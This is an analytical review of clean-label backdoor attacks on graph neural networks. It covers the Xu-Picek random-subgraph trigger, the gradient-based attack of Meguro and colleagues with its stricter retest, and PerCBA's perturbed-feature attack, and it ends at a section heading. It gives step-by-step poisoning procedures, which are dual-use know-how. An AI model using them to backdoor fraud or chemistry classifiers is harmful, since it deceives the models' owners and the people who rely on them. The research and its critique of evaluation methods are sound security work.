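# Clean-label backdoor attacks on graph data

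## How graph models learn from labels, and what a backdoor changes

A backdoor attack plants a pattern, called the trigger, in a model's training data so that the trained model assigns any input containing the trigger to a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so its owner may not notice the attack. In most backdoor attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to examples of other classes and relabels them as the target class. A clean-label attack alters only training examples that already belong to the target class, so every training label stays correct.

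The first clean-label attacks targeted image and video models. In 2022 researchers extended them to graph data, where the target is a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. GNNs are used in fraud detection, drug design and fake-news detection. Xu and Picek (2022), in *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of a network of Bitcoin transactions, in which a backdoor could lead the model to classify an illegal transaction as benign.

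### Nodes, graphs and their labels

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. Each node usually has a list of numbers called its features. In node classification, the model predicts a class for each node, typically in one large graph. Cora, a dataset used throughout this research, is a citation network with 2,708 papers as nodes and 5,429 citation links as edges. Each paper has 1,433 features, which record the words it contains, and belongs to one of seven classes. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 in total, but their model also used the unlabelled papers' features and links.

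In graph classification, a dataset contains many separate graphs, each with a single label. The graphs are usually molecules. *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020) represents atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. One of the smallest collections is MUTAG, which has 188 nitroaromatic compounds and seven types of node label, according to *CIN++* (2023). The task is to predict whether a compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*.

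What an attacker modifies differs between graph classification and node classification. Poisoning a molecule in MUTAG means altering a small, self-contained graph of about 18 atoms on average. Cora is a single citation network, so the attacker attaches a trigger to one paper's node, alongside all of that paper's real citations.

### One round of message passing

GNNs compute their predictions by message passing, a procedure in which each node updates its own list of numbers (its vector) from those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling's model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), does this in a particularly simple way. Each node collects its neighbours' vectors together with its own and takes a weighted average. It multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, the same matrix for every node, and sets negative entries to zero. For a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$, one round is

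$$h_v' = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\Big)$$

where $h$ is a node's vector, $W$ the weight matrix, and $d$ the number of a node's neighbours plus one for the node itself. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, treat the sum as a plain mean, which is close enough for most purposes.

Suppose one feature records whether a paper contains the word "genome", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a paper lacks the word but two of its three neighbours have it, the mean over the four papers is 0.5, so one round of averaging changes the paper's value from 0 to 0.5. A second round brings in the neighbours' neighbours, and after $k$ rounds a node's vector depends on the features of every node within $k$ steps.

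The same average limits how much an attacker gains by attaching one extra node. The new node would contribute a fifth of the average in this small neighbourhood, but only about a hundredth for a paper with 99 real neighbours.

Two other models appear in nearly every comparison. The graph isomorphism network (GIN), which Xu and colleagues proposed, replaces the mean with a sum and passes the result through a small neural network of its own, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP):

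$$h_v' = \mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\varepsilon)\,h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

The number $\varepsilon$, which can be fixed or learned, sets the extra weight given to the node's own vector. Using a sum instead of a mean matters because a mean keeps only proportions. A neighbourhood with two nodes of type A and two of type B has the same mean as one with a single node of each type, but a different sum. In a sum, an attacker's extra node adds its whole vector however many neighbours there are, though the rest of the sum is also larger when there are many.

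*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT). A GAT computes a score for each pair of connected nodes from their vectors, then rescales the scores across each node's neighbourhood so that they sum to one. Each node's new vector is the sum of its neighbours' transformed vectors, weighted by these scores. The weights depend on parameters learned in training, whereas those in a GCN depend only on the graph's structure, so a trigger node in a GAT can end up with far more or far less than an equal share of the weight.

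In node classification, the classifier uses each node's vector from the last round directly. Graph classification first needs a readout, which merges the vectors of all nodes into one vector for the graph, sometimes simply by adding them. GIN computes a readout after every round and concatenates the results, because early rounds describe small local patterns that later rounds blur. A trigger in a molecule can therefore affect the prediction both through its neighbours' vectors and through its own nodes' direct contribution to the readout.

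### Poison, train, trigger

An attacker might use a label-flipping attack, which many papers call "dirty-label", on a collection like MUTAG to make mutagenic compounds pass as harmless. The target class would then be "non-mutagenic".

1. The attacker takes some mutagenic compounds from the training set, inserts the trigger (a small fixed pattern of bonds, for instance) and relabels them as non-mutagenic.
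2. The victim trains a model on the whole set in the ordinary way. The relabelled compounds look mutagenic in every respect except the trigger, and the model learns to connect the trigger with the target class.
3. At test time the attacker inserts the trigger into a new mutagenic compound, and the model classifies it as non-mutagenic.

A clean-label attack changes only the first step. The attacker inserts the trigger into compounds that are already non-mutagenic and leaves their labels alone. Training and the test-time attack proceed as before, but the trigger now appears in training only alongside the ordinary features of the target class, and at test time it has to outweigh the features of a different class. Label-flipping puts examples of the trigger alongside those other features in the training data. In *Gradient-Based Clean Label Backdoor Attack to Graph Neural Networks*, Meguro, Kato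 and colleagues (2024) regard label-flipping as the easier attack because the relabelled graphs move the model's decision boundary directly.

Here, a "correct label" is the label the example had before it was poisoned. Xu and Picek rewire part of each poisoned molecule and do not test whether the altered structure would still have the chemical property its label records.

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) sets out the limits on a clean-label attacker in node classification. During training, the attacker may attach triggers to a limited number of labelled nodes of the target class but may not change any labels. At test time, the attacker may attach triggers only to the nodes under attack. The attacker doesn't know the victim model's architecture or settings, so they design the trigger on a surrogate model and rely on it also working on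 the victim model. There are also limits on how large and how conspicuous the trigger can be.

Meguro and colleagues study both a gray-box case, in which the attacker knows only the training graphs, and a white-box case, in which the attacker knows the victim model's parameters. They also let the attacker poison a target-class graph only if the attacker's own model already classifies it correctly. They argue that a target-class graph the model assigns to another class works much like a relabelled graph, even though its label is correct.

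Attackers often accept these limits because they cannot change the labels. Zhang and colleagues say that experts on the dataset owner's side usually do the labelling, and they cite Twitter's labels for fake accounts, which are stored in a well-protected back-end system. An outsider might well create accounts and connect them to others without access to that system. Changed labels also leave evidence. Xu and Picek describe a check in which a defender extracts the substructures typical of each class with GNNExplainer, a tool that finds the parts of a graph behind a prediction, and then looks for graphs that lack the substructures of their labelled class. This check would flag a relabelled molecule but should not flag one with its correct label.

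Clean-label attacks assume an attacker who can change the graph but not the labels. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (Dai and Sun, 2024) considers the reverse case, an outsourced annotator who can change labels but not the graph. The attack relabels nodes that already have high values in certain features and uses those features as the trigger at test time. Because it poisons only the labels, it is not a clean-label attack, despite the similar name.

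### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

Training shows most clearly what the attacker gives up. The model computes a score $z_k$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The loss for one example, the cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. For every poisoned example, relabelled or not, that label is the target class $t$. Since

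$$-\ln p = -z_t + \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

the derivative of the loss with respect to the target-class score is $p - 1$. Its size is $1 - p$. Gradient descent raises the score with a force proportional to that number, and the force reaches the weights that respond to the trigger only by way of the scores.

The following figures are made up for illustration. They describe a model that has already learned the ordinary features of each class.

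| Poisoned example | $p$ for the target class | Push on the target-class score |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled, from another class | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Correctly labelled, typical | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Correctly labelled, hard to classify | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The relabelled example pushes the model's weights about twenty times as hard as the typical correctly labelled one, and more of that push goes to the weights on the trigger. A relabelled paper shares its words and citations with many correctly labelled papers of its true class, and training on those papers counteracts changes to the weights on the shared features. None of those papers carries the trigger, so they don't counteract the new association between the trigger and the assigned label. In a correctly labelled example, the ordinary features already predict the right class, so the push is small and most of it can go to the weights on those features.

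The twenty-to-one ratio describes only one point in training. At the start, a model with seven classes gives each class a probability of roughly one in seven, so every example pushes with a strength of about 0.86, whatever its history. The difference appears as the model learns the ordinary features. The model has to learn a clean-label trigger before that happens, or learn it from examples that stay hard.

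Researchers encountered this problem with images before graphs. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported that a standard image attack largely failed when restricted to correctly labelled images. Even at 25% poisoning, attack success exceeded 50% for only one class. The paper's remedy was to alter the poisoned images slightly to make them harder to classify, which in effect moves them from the second row of the table towards the third. Xu and Picek doubted that the difficulty carries over to graphs, reasoning that a GNN may learn a trigger subgraph in addition to the substructures it already uses. Zhang and colleagues later found that label-flipping attacks on graphs do become weaker when restricted to correctly labelled nodes.

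The papers also disagree about whether examples like the one in the third row count as clean-label. In a two-class task such as MUTAG, $p = 0.40$ means the model puts the example in the wrong class, so the rule of Meguro and colleagues would forbid its use if the attacker's model gave that figure. With seven classes, 0.40 can still be the highest probability, and the same rule would then allow the example. Zhang and colleagues instead rank candidate nodes partly by this probability, preferring lower values. Neither approach changes any labels, but an attacker who can freely choose hard examples gets much of the effect that relabelling would have had.

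### Measuring an attack

Three quantities recur in the experiments. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from non-target classes that the model assigns to the target class. The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy of a model trained on clean data minus that of the backdoored model, both measured on untriggered inputs. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger or, in a label-only attack, has changed labels.

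Papers count the ASR differently, which can change the result considerably. Xu and Picek insert the trigger only into test graphs from outside the target class, since graphs inside it would count as successes without any attack. They do not remove graphs that a clean model would have misclassified. In a two-class task, every such error assigns the graph to the target class and is therefore counted as a success. Meguro and colleagues exclude these errors by counting an attack as successful only if a clean model classified the graph correctly before the trigger was inserted. The correction is substantial, since the clean GCN they trained on MUTAG was right only 74.73% of the time.

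Even the stricter count doesn't establish that poisoning caused the errors, because a trigger that makes a large or well-aimed change to the input may fool a model that never saw poisoned data. To rule that out, an experimenter has to run the triggered inputs through a model trained on unpoisoned data, called a no-poison control. If that model fails too, the attack is at least partly an ordinary adversarial change to the input, and the poisoning explains less of its success.

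The clean accuracy drop needs careful interpretation on small datasets. The usual test set for MUTAG is a fifth of the dataset, or about 38 molecules, so each molecule accounts for 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. Reported drops of one or two points on MUTAG are averages over repeated runs and amount to less than one more misclassified molecule per run. Some reported drops are negative, meaning the poisoned model did slightly better than the clean one.

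In a clean-label attack, the attacker can poison only examples from the target class, so the poisoning rate cannot exceed that class's share of the training set. Kipf and Welling use 20 labelled papers from each of Cora's seven classes, so poisoning every labelled paper in the target class would give a rate of 20 out of 140, or 14%. Even a low rate can affect a large share of the target class. MUTAG's smaller class has 63 compounds, of which about 50 fall in a training set of 150. If that class is the target, a poisoning rate of 10% means 15 compounds, nearly a third of the class's training examples.

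## The first attack on whole graphs, 2022, and its retest, 2024

Earlier work on images gave Xu and Picek little reason to expect a clean-label attack on graphs to succeed. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tested such attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their trigger was a three-pixel-wide black-and-white square in one corner of the image. When the poisoned images were relabelled, 75 were enough to plant a backdoor, but without relabelling the attack largely failed even with 1,250, a quarter of the target class.

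Turner and colleagues' explanation of the failure is similar to the loss calculation above. They say the model can recognise an aeroplane without the square, so training links the square to the class only weakly.

To remedy this, they distorted the images before adding the square. With aeroplanes as the target class and 75 poisoned images, the larger distortions raised the ASR from almost zero to over 70%, though a few of the images began to look mislabelled. In their later paper, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, they removed the square from the distorted images and measured the loss again. The loss stayed high throughout training, so the model was relying on the square to classify them.

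The near-zero ASR is also a check on the trigger. If the square alone could push images into the aeroplane class, the ASR would have been well above zero even when the poisoning failed. The early graph experiments have no comparable figure, so their results are harder to interpret.

### A random subgraph as the trigger

Xu and Picek took a trigger from earlier label-flipping attacks on graphs and inserted it, without using distortion, only into members of the target class.

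1. The attacker draws one random graph from the Erdős-Rényi model, which links each pair of nodes independently with the same probability, here 0.8. The random graph has a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in the dataset.
2. The attacker picks target-class graphs at random from the training set, at a poisoning rate of 10%.
3. In each of them, the attacker picks as many nodes as the trigger has, again at random, and replaces the links among them with the trigger's links. The nodes keep their features and the graph keeps its label.
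4. The altered graphs take the place of the originals, and a model that has already learned from clean data goes through further training on the new set.
5. At test time, the attacker inserts the same random graph into graphs from outside the target class.

They tested the attack on MUTAG and on NCI1, a set of 4,110 chemical compounds that laboratories had screened for activity against lung and ovarian cancer cells. The average NCI1 compound has about 30 atoms and 32 bonds, and the trigger covers six of those atoms, or a fifth. Six atoms form 15 pairs. In a typical compound, about one pair among six randomly chosen atoms would be bonded, but after the attack about 12 are linked. This gives the compound a third more links, with all the new ones among those six atoms. Each of the six then has nearly six neighbours on average, while carbon can form at most four bonds. The model's input contains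 only nodes and links, so the attack can work even if the compound is chemically impossible, but the change is much larger than adding a small square to the corner of a photograph.

Their description doesn't make clear whether the 10% is a share of the whole training set or of the target class. On NCI1, that would be about 330 poisoned compounds in the first case and 165 in the second.

| Dataset | Model | ASR (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy drop |
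|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | GCN | 87.83% (1.03) | 0.16 points |
| MUTAG | GIN | 84.86% (1.68) | 2.24 points |
| NCI1 | GCN | 98.47% (1.30) | 0.88 points |
| NCI1 | GIN | 97.62% (2.03) | 1.01 points |

The NCI1 figures are based on about 411 test compounds from outside the target class, so each compound changes the result by about a quarter of a percentage point. The MUTAG test set has only about 25 such compounds if the smaller class is the target, making each worth 4 points, or about 13 if the larger class is the target, making each worth nearly 8. Xu and Picek do not say which class they chose, but either way the three-point difference between GCN and GIN on MUTAG is smaller than the effect of one compound.

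They also do not report the size or clean accuracy of their models, or the number of runs, and they did not run a label-flipping attack for comparison. The doctoral thesis *Connecting the dots* (Xu, 2024), on backdoor attacks against GNNs, repeats the attack and its results unchanged and supplies none of the missing details.

### Why graphs might differ from images

Xu and Picek knew of the failure on images and suggested why their result differed. In their account, a GNN classifies a graph by finding particular substructures in it. When many graphs of a class contain the trigger, the model learns the trigger as another substructure of that class, and then assigns the class to any graph that contains one of these substructures. They attribute this to the "redundant learning capability" of GNNs, meaning that a model can learn a further pattern even when it already has enough patterns to classify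 the graphs.

This argument describes how a model would behave once it had learned the trigger. It doesn't explain why the model would learn the trigger when the compound's ordinary substructures already predict the label, which was Turner and colleagues' objection. It's also unclear whether the argument is specific to graphs, since image classifiers pick up on recurring parts too. At test time, a mutagenic compound with the trigger still contains the substructures of mutagenic compounds, so the attack also depends on the trigger outweighing them in the model's prediction.

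The size of the trigger suggests a different explanation. The square in the image attack covers less than 1% of the picture and leaves the aeroplane intact, whereas the random subgraph rewires a fifth of the compound and may well break up the substructures that identify its class. If so, the poisoned compounds are hard to classify without the trigger, and the rewiring unintentionally has the same effect as the image researchers' distortions. This explanation would also fit the choice of an already trained model. Such a model assigns a high probability to most unaltered target-class compounds, so training on them changes its weights very little. For the attack to work, the model would have to assign a lower probability to the rewired compounds. Xu and Picek tested neither explanation, and they present theirs as a possibility.

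It's also possible that the trigger works partly without poisoning, because adding a cluster of links could lead even a clean model to assign a compound to the target class. The experiments can't rule this out because they didn't include a control model trained on unpoisoned data.

### The retest

In February 2024, Meguro and colleagues reran the Xu-Picek attack alongside their own new attack. They kept the edge probability of 0.8 and added two datasets, PROTEINS (1,113 protein graphs) and DHFR (756 graphs of chemical compounds). They always targeted the smaller class. They tested poisoning rates from 1% to 10% and averaged ten runs for each setting.

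The 2024 retest applied the two stricter conditions described earlier. The attacker's model must classify a graph correctly before the graph can be poisoned, and a clean model must classify a graph correctly before an attack on it counts as a success. In the gray-box case, the attacker's model is a GIN when the victim is a GCN, and a GCN when the victim is a GIN. The Xu-Picek trigger is random and can be generated without the attacker's model, so in this attack the model only determines which graphs can be poisoned.

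On NCI1, the ASR fell from 98.47% to 33.48% for the GCN and from 97.62% to 37.45% for the GIN. On MUTAG, it fell from 87.83% to 13.11% for the GCN and from 84.86% to 21.05% for the GIN. Meguro and colleagues conclude that the original evaluation overestimated the attack and that the attack is "not so successful in practice."

### How a weak classifier raises the success rate

The models in the retest were not very accurate. On NCI1, which has two classes of almost equal size, the GCN classified 65.43% of clean test graphs correctly. With a classifier like this, the counting method makes a large difference to the results.

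Suppose a clean model correctly classifies 65 of 100 test graphs from outside the target class and puts the other 35 in the target class. If an attacker inserts a trigger that has no effect, Xu and Picek would count those 35 errors as successes, for an ASR of 35%, while the stricter rule would give 0%. The table extends the example to a trigger that moves 30 more graphs into the target class, and to a better classifier. It assumes the trigger doesn't change the existing errors.

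| Clean model right on | Graphs the trigger moves | ASR, all errors counted | ASR, new errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 of 100 | 0 | 35% | 0% |
| 65 of 100 | 30 | 65% | 30% |
| 90 of 100 | 30 | 40% | 30% |

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall comes from counting. On NCI1, the Xu-Picek attack scored 33.48% under the strict rule. Adding back the 34.57% of graphs that the clean GCN got wrong gives about 68%, still 30 points below the original 98.47%. For the GCN on MUTAG, the sum is about 38%, against an original 87.83%. These estimates assume that the clean model errs equally often in both classes. If its errors fell mostly on the non-target class, counting would explain more of the fall. That seems unlikely on MUTAG, because the non-target class is twice as large as the target class and a weak classifier tends to favour the larger class.

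The rule about which graphs to poison could well account for more of the fall. Suppose the attacker picks 330 target-class compounds from NCI1 at random, and the attacker's model gets 30 to 35% of them wrong, as it does on test data. The model would then put roughly 100 to 115 of the poisoned compounds in the other class. Training on these compounds, which make up more than 3% of the training set, teaches the trigger in almost the same way as relabelling would. The rule of Meguro and colleagues excludes all of them. A weak classifier therefore helps the original attack in two ways, because some of the poisoned graphs act as if relabelled and some of the classifier's errors look like successful attacks.

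### What else changed between the two studies

Neither estimate establishes the cause, because the two studies differ in more than their rules. Meguro and colleagues used small networks, with two layers of 16 and 8 units, while Xu and Picek do not give the size of theirs. If the attack depends on a model's capacity to learn a pattern it doesn't need, a small network would be harder to attack regardless of the rules.

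The training sets differ too. Xu and Picek replace the original graphs with the poisoned ones, whereas Meguro and colleagues add the poisoned graphs and keep the originals. Every poisoned graph then has an unaltered twin with the same label, from which the model learns to recognise the class without the trigger. Meguro and colleagues also seem to train each victim model from scratch, while Xu and Picek start from a trained model. The target class may differ as well, since only the later paper states it.

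To separate the effect of the rules from all this, someone would have to run the attack on the same models under both sets of rules, and Meguro and colleagues did not report such a run. Their results show that the attack is weak against small models under strict conditions and that the 2022 figures don't hold generally, but not that those figures would fall by the same amount on the models that produced them.

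Later researchers have kept using the trigger as a baseline. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (2025) tests it on larger networks, with three layers of 64 units. The paper also describes clean-label attacks as weaker than label-flipping ones. Zhang and colleagues, who call the attack ERBA, adapted it to node classification with a trigger of three nodes.

### A trigger fitted to each graph

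Meguro and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Xu-Picek attack to its fixed trigger. The trigger is a random subgraph that isn't adapted to the graph it is inserted into, so its effectiveness depends entirely on its density. A defender can also look for the pattern because it recurs in every poisoned graph. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) similarly criticizes the attack for relying on a dense subgraph, which raises the risk of detection.

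Their alternative changes different links in each graph. It uses graph embeddings from the attacker's own model, which is trained on the clean training set. A graph's embedding is the vector that the model's readout produces for the whole graph. The classifier's prediction depends only on this vector, so moving a graph's embedding towards those of another class tends to change the graph's predicted class.

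The attack needs source graphs from outside the target class, which the attacker wants the victim to misclassify, and target graphs from the target class, which the attacker will use as poison. The attacker picks the source graphs for which the model gives the lowest probability to their own class, which lie nearest the decision boundary. The attacker then picks the same number of target graphs with the highest probability for their own class, which lie farthest from the boundary. A source graph near the boundary should cross it easily when moved towards a target graph deep inside the other region.

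Next the attacker pairs them. A greedy procedure goes through the source graphs and gives each one the nearest target graph, where the distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\ell(h_s, h_t) = 1 - \cos(h_s, h_t)$$

Pairing gives the attacker a direction in which to change each graph. The attacker then has to find which links to add or remove to bring each pair closer together.

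### Scoring the links

A graph's links can be written as a matrix $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 if they don't. The attacker computes the gradient of the distance $\ell$ with respect to each entry, as if links could vary smoothly between 0 and 1. A positive gradient means that strengthening the link would push the two graphs apart. A negative one means that it would bring them closer. The score of a link is

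$$\mathrm{Score}_{ij} = (2A_{ij} - 1)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The factor $2A_{ij}-1$ equals $+1$ for an existing link and $-1$ for a missing one. It is there because an existing link can only be removed and a missing one can only be added. Flipping a link changes $A_{ij}$ by $1-2A_{ij}$, so the expected change in distance is

$$\Delta\ell \approx (1-2A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial A_{ij}} = -\mathrm{Score}_{ij}$$

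The score is thus the predicted reduction in distance from flipping that one link. Some made-up gradients show the four possible cases.

| Link now | Gradient | Score | Effect of flipping the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | +0.3 | +0.3 | Removing it brings the pair closer |
| Missing | −0.2 | +0.2 | Adding it brings the pair closer |
| Present | −0.1 | −0.1 | Removing it moves the pair apart |
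| Missing | +0.4 | −0.4 | Adding it moves the pair apart |

The attacker flips the $m$ links with the highest scores. The flipped links are the trigger, which can differ from graph to graph. Meguro and colleagues do not give a value for $m$, but they say that MUTAG's smaller graphs receive smaller triggers.

The scores are only approximate because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to one link while all the others stay the same, whereas the attacker computes the gradient once and then fully flips several links together. Two flips that each look useful may overlap or cancel out. The published results don't include how close the paired graphs get.

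### Why the source graphs come first

In the first pass, the attacker moves each source graph towards its paired target graph, which stays fixed. In the second pass, the attacker pairs the two groups again and moves each target graph towards one of the altered source graphs. The attacker then adds the altered target graphs to the victim's training set with their correct labels, and uses the altered source graphs as inputs for the attack at test time.

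Meguro and colleagues give two reasons for altering the source graphs before the target graphs. First, the target graphs are still deep inside their own region when the source graphs make their large move, so that move is aimed well past the boundary. In the reverse order, the target graphs would already be closer to the boundary, and the source graphs would have less far to go. Second, the target graphs can then be moved towards the altered source graphs, and training on them with the target label extends the target region to cover the source graphs' new positions. The reasoning is plausible, but Meguro and colleagues did not test the reverse order to see how much the order matters.

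The attack picks target graphs that have a high probability for their own class. The loss calculation in the previous section showed that such examples have the least influence on training. The second pass changes this by moving them towards the other class, which makes them harder to classify. The image researchers did the same with their distortions. The strict rule about poisoning is therefore weaker than it seems. It forbids graphs that are already hard for the attacker's model to classify, but it applies before the alteration, so the attacker can still make an easy graph hard afterwards.

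### Gains over the random subgraph

The results below are for the gray-box case, at a poisoning rate of 10%, or the highest rate possible if there were too few suitable graphs to reach 10%. Clean accuracy is the victim model's accuracy without poisoning.

| Dataset | Victim | Clean accuracy | ASR, Xu-Picek attack | ASR, Meguro attack | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | GCN | 65.43% | 33.48% | 68.56% | 35.08 |
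| NCI1 | GIN | 70.91% | 37.45% | 73.44% | 35.99 |
| PROTEINS | GCN | 74.43% | 20.39% | 67.03% | 46.64 |
| PROTEINS | GIN | 74.61% | 30.49% | 66.82% | 36.33 |
| DHFR | GCN | 70.72% | 24.63% | 54.43% | 29.80 |
| DHFR | GIN | 72.43% | 35.62% | 72.99% | 37.37 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 74.73% | 13.11% | 18.77% | 5.66 |
| MUTAG | GIN | 79.47% | 21.05% | 73.24% | 52.19 |

On the three datasets other than MUTAG, the gains range from about 30 to 47 points on both architectures, and this consistency is the best evidence for the attack. MUTAG has both the largest gain and the smallest. With 25 non-target test graphs, the smallest gain, 5.66 points, amounts to between one and two molecules per run. There may have been only 19 such graphs, because all four MUTAG results with full knowledge of the victim are multiples of 1/190, as ten runs of 19 graphs would produce. One graph would then account for more than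 5 points.

The attack lowers the victim's clean accuracy somewhat more than the random subgraph does. On NCI1 the drop is 3.31 points for the GCN and 2.83 for the GIN, compared with less than one point for the Xu-Picek attack. The largest drop, for the GIN on MUTAG, is 7.89 points, or three extra errors among 38 test molecules. The attack was therefore easiest to notice from the victim's accuracy in the same setting where it had its largest gain over the random subgraph, 52 points.

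The choice of source graphs also favours the attack. The ASR covers only the source graphs that the attacker selected, which were the ones the model was least sure about. A success rate of 70% on these graphs doesn't mean that an attacker could have any compound misclassified 70% of the time. An attacker who needs to hide a particular illegal transaction can't switch to one that is easier to misclassify. Meguro and colleagues do not say whether they tested the Xu-Picek attack on the same source graphs, so the selection could explain part of the gap between the attacks.

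There is also some doubt about how they applied their counting rule. In several settings the attack unexpectedly did better when the surrogate differed from the victim than when the attacker knew the victim's parameters. They suggest that the victim had misclassified some of the source graphs from the start, but under their rule such graphs should not count as successes. The explanation makes sense only if they checked the graphs with a model other than the clean version of the victim, perhaps the attacker's. In that case, the gray-box results still include a few of the errors the rule was supposed to remove.

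### The missing control

Meguro and colleagues did not run a no-poison control. This control matters more for their attack than for the Xu-Picek attack because their counting rule doesn't account for how a clean model classifies a source graph containing the trigger.

That check matters because the attack prepares its test inputs the way one would construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model. It takes graphs near the decision boundary of a cleanly trained model and uses that model's gradients to move them towards the other side. Some of the altered source graphs probably fool a clean model. Suppose 40 out of 100 would do so, and 70 out of 100 fool the poisoned model. The reported ASR would be 70%, but the poisoning would have added only 30 points. An attacker who could reach 40% without access to the training data might not think the other 30 points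 worth the trouble.

The results at different poisoning rates give some indirect evidence. As the rate rose from 1% to 10%, the ASR of the Meguro attack rose by more than 40 points in the most favourable setting. An attack that worked only by altering test inputs would not respond like this, so the poisoning clearly contributes something there. However, the experiments have no run at 0%, and the ASR at 1% can't have been negligible everywhere. If the largest rise was between 40 and 50 points, an attack with an ASR of 73% at the 10% rate must have had an ASR above 20% at the 1% rate.

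In the same series of runs, the ASR of the Xu-Picek attack rose by at most about 20 points over the same range, and Meguro and colleagues describe it as relatively stable. Ten times as much poison made little difference in most settings. The model may learn the trigger from very few examples and gain nothing from more. Alternatively, a good part of the measured success may come from the dense cluster of links itself, which would also disturb a clean model. The second explanation seems more likely for small models that were never very accurate, given how much of the compound the trigger rewires. Testing it would take little computation, since the clean models already existed and only needed to classify the triggered graphs.

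## Attacks on single nodes, 2023 to early 2025

In node classification, all the nodes belong to one connected graph and often only a few of them have labels, whereas in a molecule dataset every training graph has a label and none is linked to another. In Kipf and Welling's division of Cora, a clean-label attacker has only 20 papers to choose from. Other experimenters label far more of the graph, and in the attacks below the labelled share ranges from 0.3% to 70% of the nodes.

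The links also make the effects of poisoning harder to contain, because message passing carries a poisoned node's altered features to its neighbours, which can lower the model's accuracy on clean nodes. A node under attack also keeps its real neighbours, and if most of them share its true class, their features weaken the trigger's effect.

The attacker can put the trigger in the node's own features or in new nodes linked to it. A GCN gives both kinds of trigger about the same weight, because it averages a node with its neighbours and treats it much like one of them. GraphSAGE, another common GNN, keeps a node's own vector out of the average and learns separate weights for it. The neighbours therefore don't dilute a trigger in the node's own features, but they still dilute one in an added node.

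The two kinds of trigger also require different access. To plant a feature trigger, an attacker has to edit an existing node's record, whereas a node trigger only requires creating and linking a new node. Zhang and colleagues consider node triggers more realistic in a social or transaction network, where an attacker can easily register new accounts but can't easily edit other people's.

### Perturbed features on unlabelled nodes

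In August 2023, Yang, Li and colleagues described in *PerCBA* what they believed to be the first clean-label attack on node classification. The attack poisons unlabelled nodes because labelled ones are scarce.

1. The attacker randomly picks 100 unlabelled nodes that have no links. If there are too few, the attacker takes the least connected nodes and removes their links.
2. In each of these nodes, the attacker sets 60 evenly spaced features to 1. This is the trigger.
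3. The attacker then adds a second change, computed separately for each node, which moves the node's internal representation towards that of a target-class node.
4. All other unlabelled nodes receive a weaker change of the same kind, meant to make the model less sensitive to such changes and preserve its accuracy.
5. The victim model, already trained on clean data, goes through further training on the altered graph.

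The change in the third step comes from the search for adversarial examples. If $u$ is the node with its trigger, $s_t$ a node of the target class and $l$ the model without its output layer, the attacker looks for the change $\sigma$ that minimises

$$\lVert\, l(u+\sigma) - l(s_t)\,\rVert_2$$

subject to a limit on the size of the result. The attacker applies it to only 20% of the features. Computing it requires the victim's own parameters, so this is a white-box attack.

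Yang and colleagues report poisoning rates from 0.2% to 3.6%, which count only the 100 nodes with triggers. The fourth step also changes all the other unlabelled nodes, and unlabelled nodes make up at least 94% of the graph in each of their five datasets. The low rate is a poor measure of how much data the attacker has to alter.

| Dataset | ASR, GCN | ASR, GAT | ASR, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
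| Cora | 60.20% | 41.51% | 89.60% |
| Citeseer | 34.08% | 47.00% | 70.34% |
| Pubmed | 71.01% | 43.08% | 91.85% |
| DBLP | 89.62% | 86.52% | 96.25% |
| Physics | 90.48% | 49.92% | 83.45% |

The 96.25% in the abstract is the best of these figures, and the average over all 15 is about 70%. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 4.57 points, for GAT on Cora. The ASR also varied with the target class. With a GCN on Cora, it was 79.05% for probabilistic methods and 39.43% for reinforcement learning.

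GraphSAGE has the highest ASR on four of the five datasets. This may be because neighbours dilute a feature trigger in the other two models, but Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their experiments do include something close to a no-poison control. They measured the ASR throughout training, and it was very low until the poisoned nodes came in, then rose quickly. When they varied the poisoning rate for the GCN on Cora, the ASR started at 0 and levelled off at around 66%. The trigger therefore does little to a clean model, and most of the measured success comes from the poisoning.

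It's less clear how the model learns from the poisoned nodes. In ordinary GCN training, the loss covers only labelled nodes. An unlabelled node affects the loss only through its links, so one without links has no effect. Yang and colleagues say that the poisoned nodes join the clean data in semi-supervised training, but they do not say how these nodes enter the loss. The training method may use the model's own predictions as labels for unlabelled nodes. In that case, the perturbation would lead the model to assign the target class to the poisoned nodes and then train on those wrong labels, even though the attacker had changed no labels.

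Yang and colleagues call the attack clean-label because it changes no labels. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, under which the attacker poisons only examples already labelled with the target class, so its results can't show what an attacker loses by keeping to that class.

### A trigger copied from a real node

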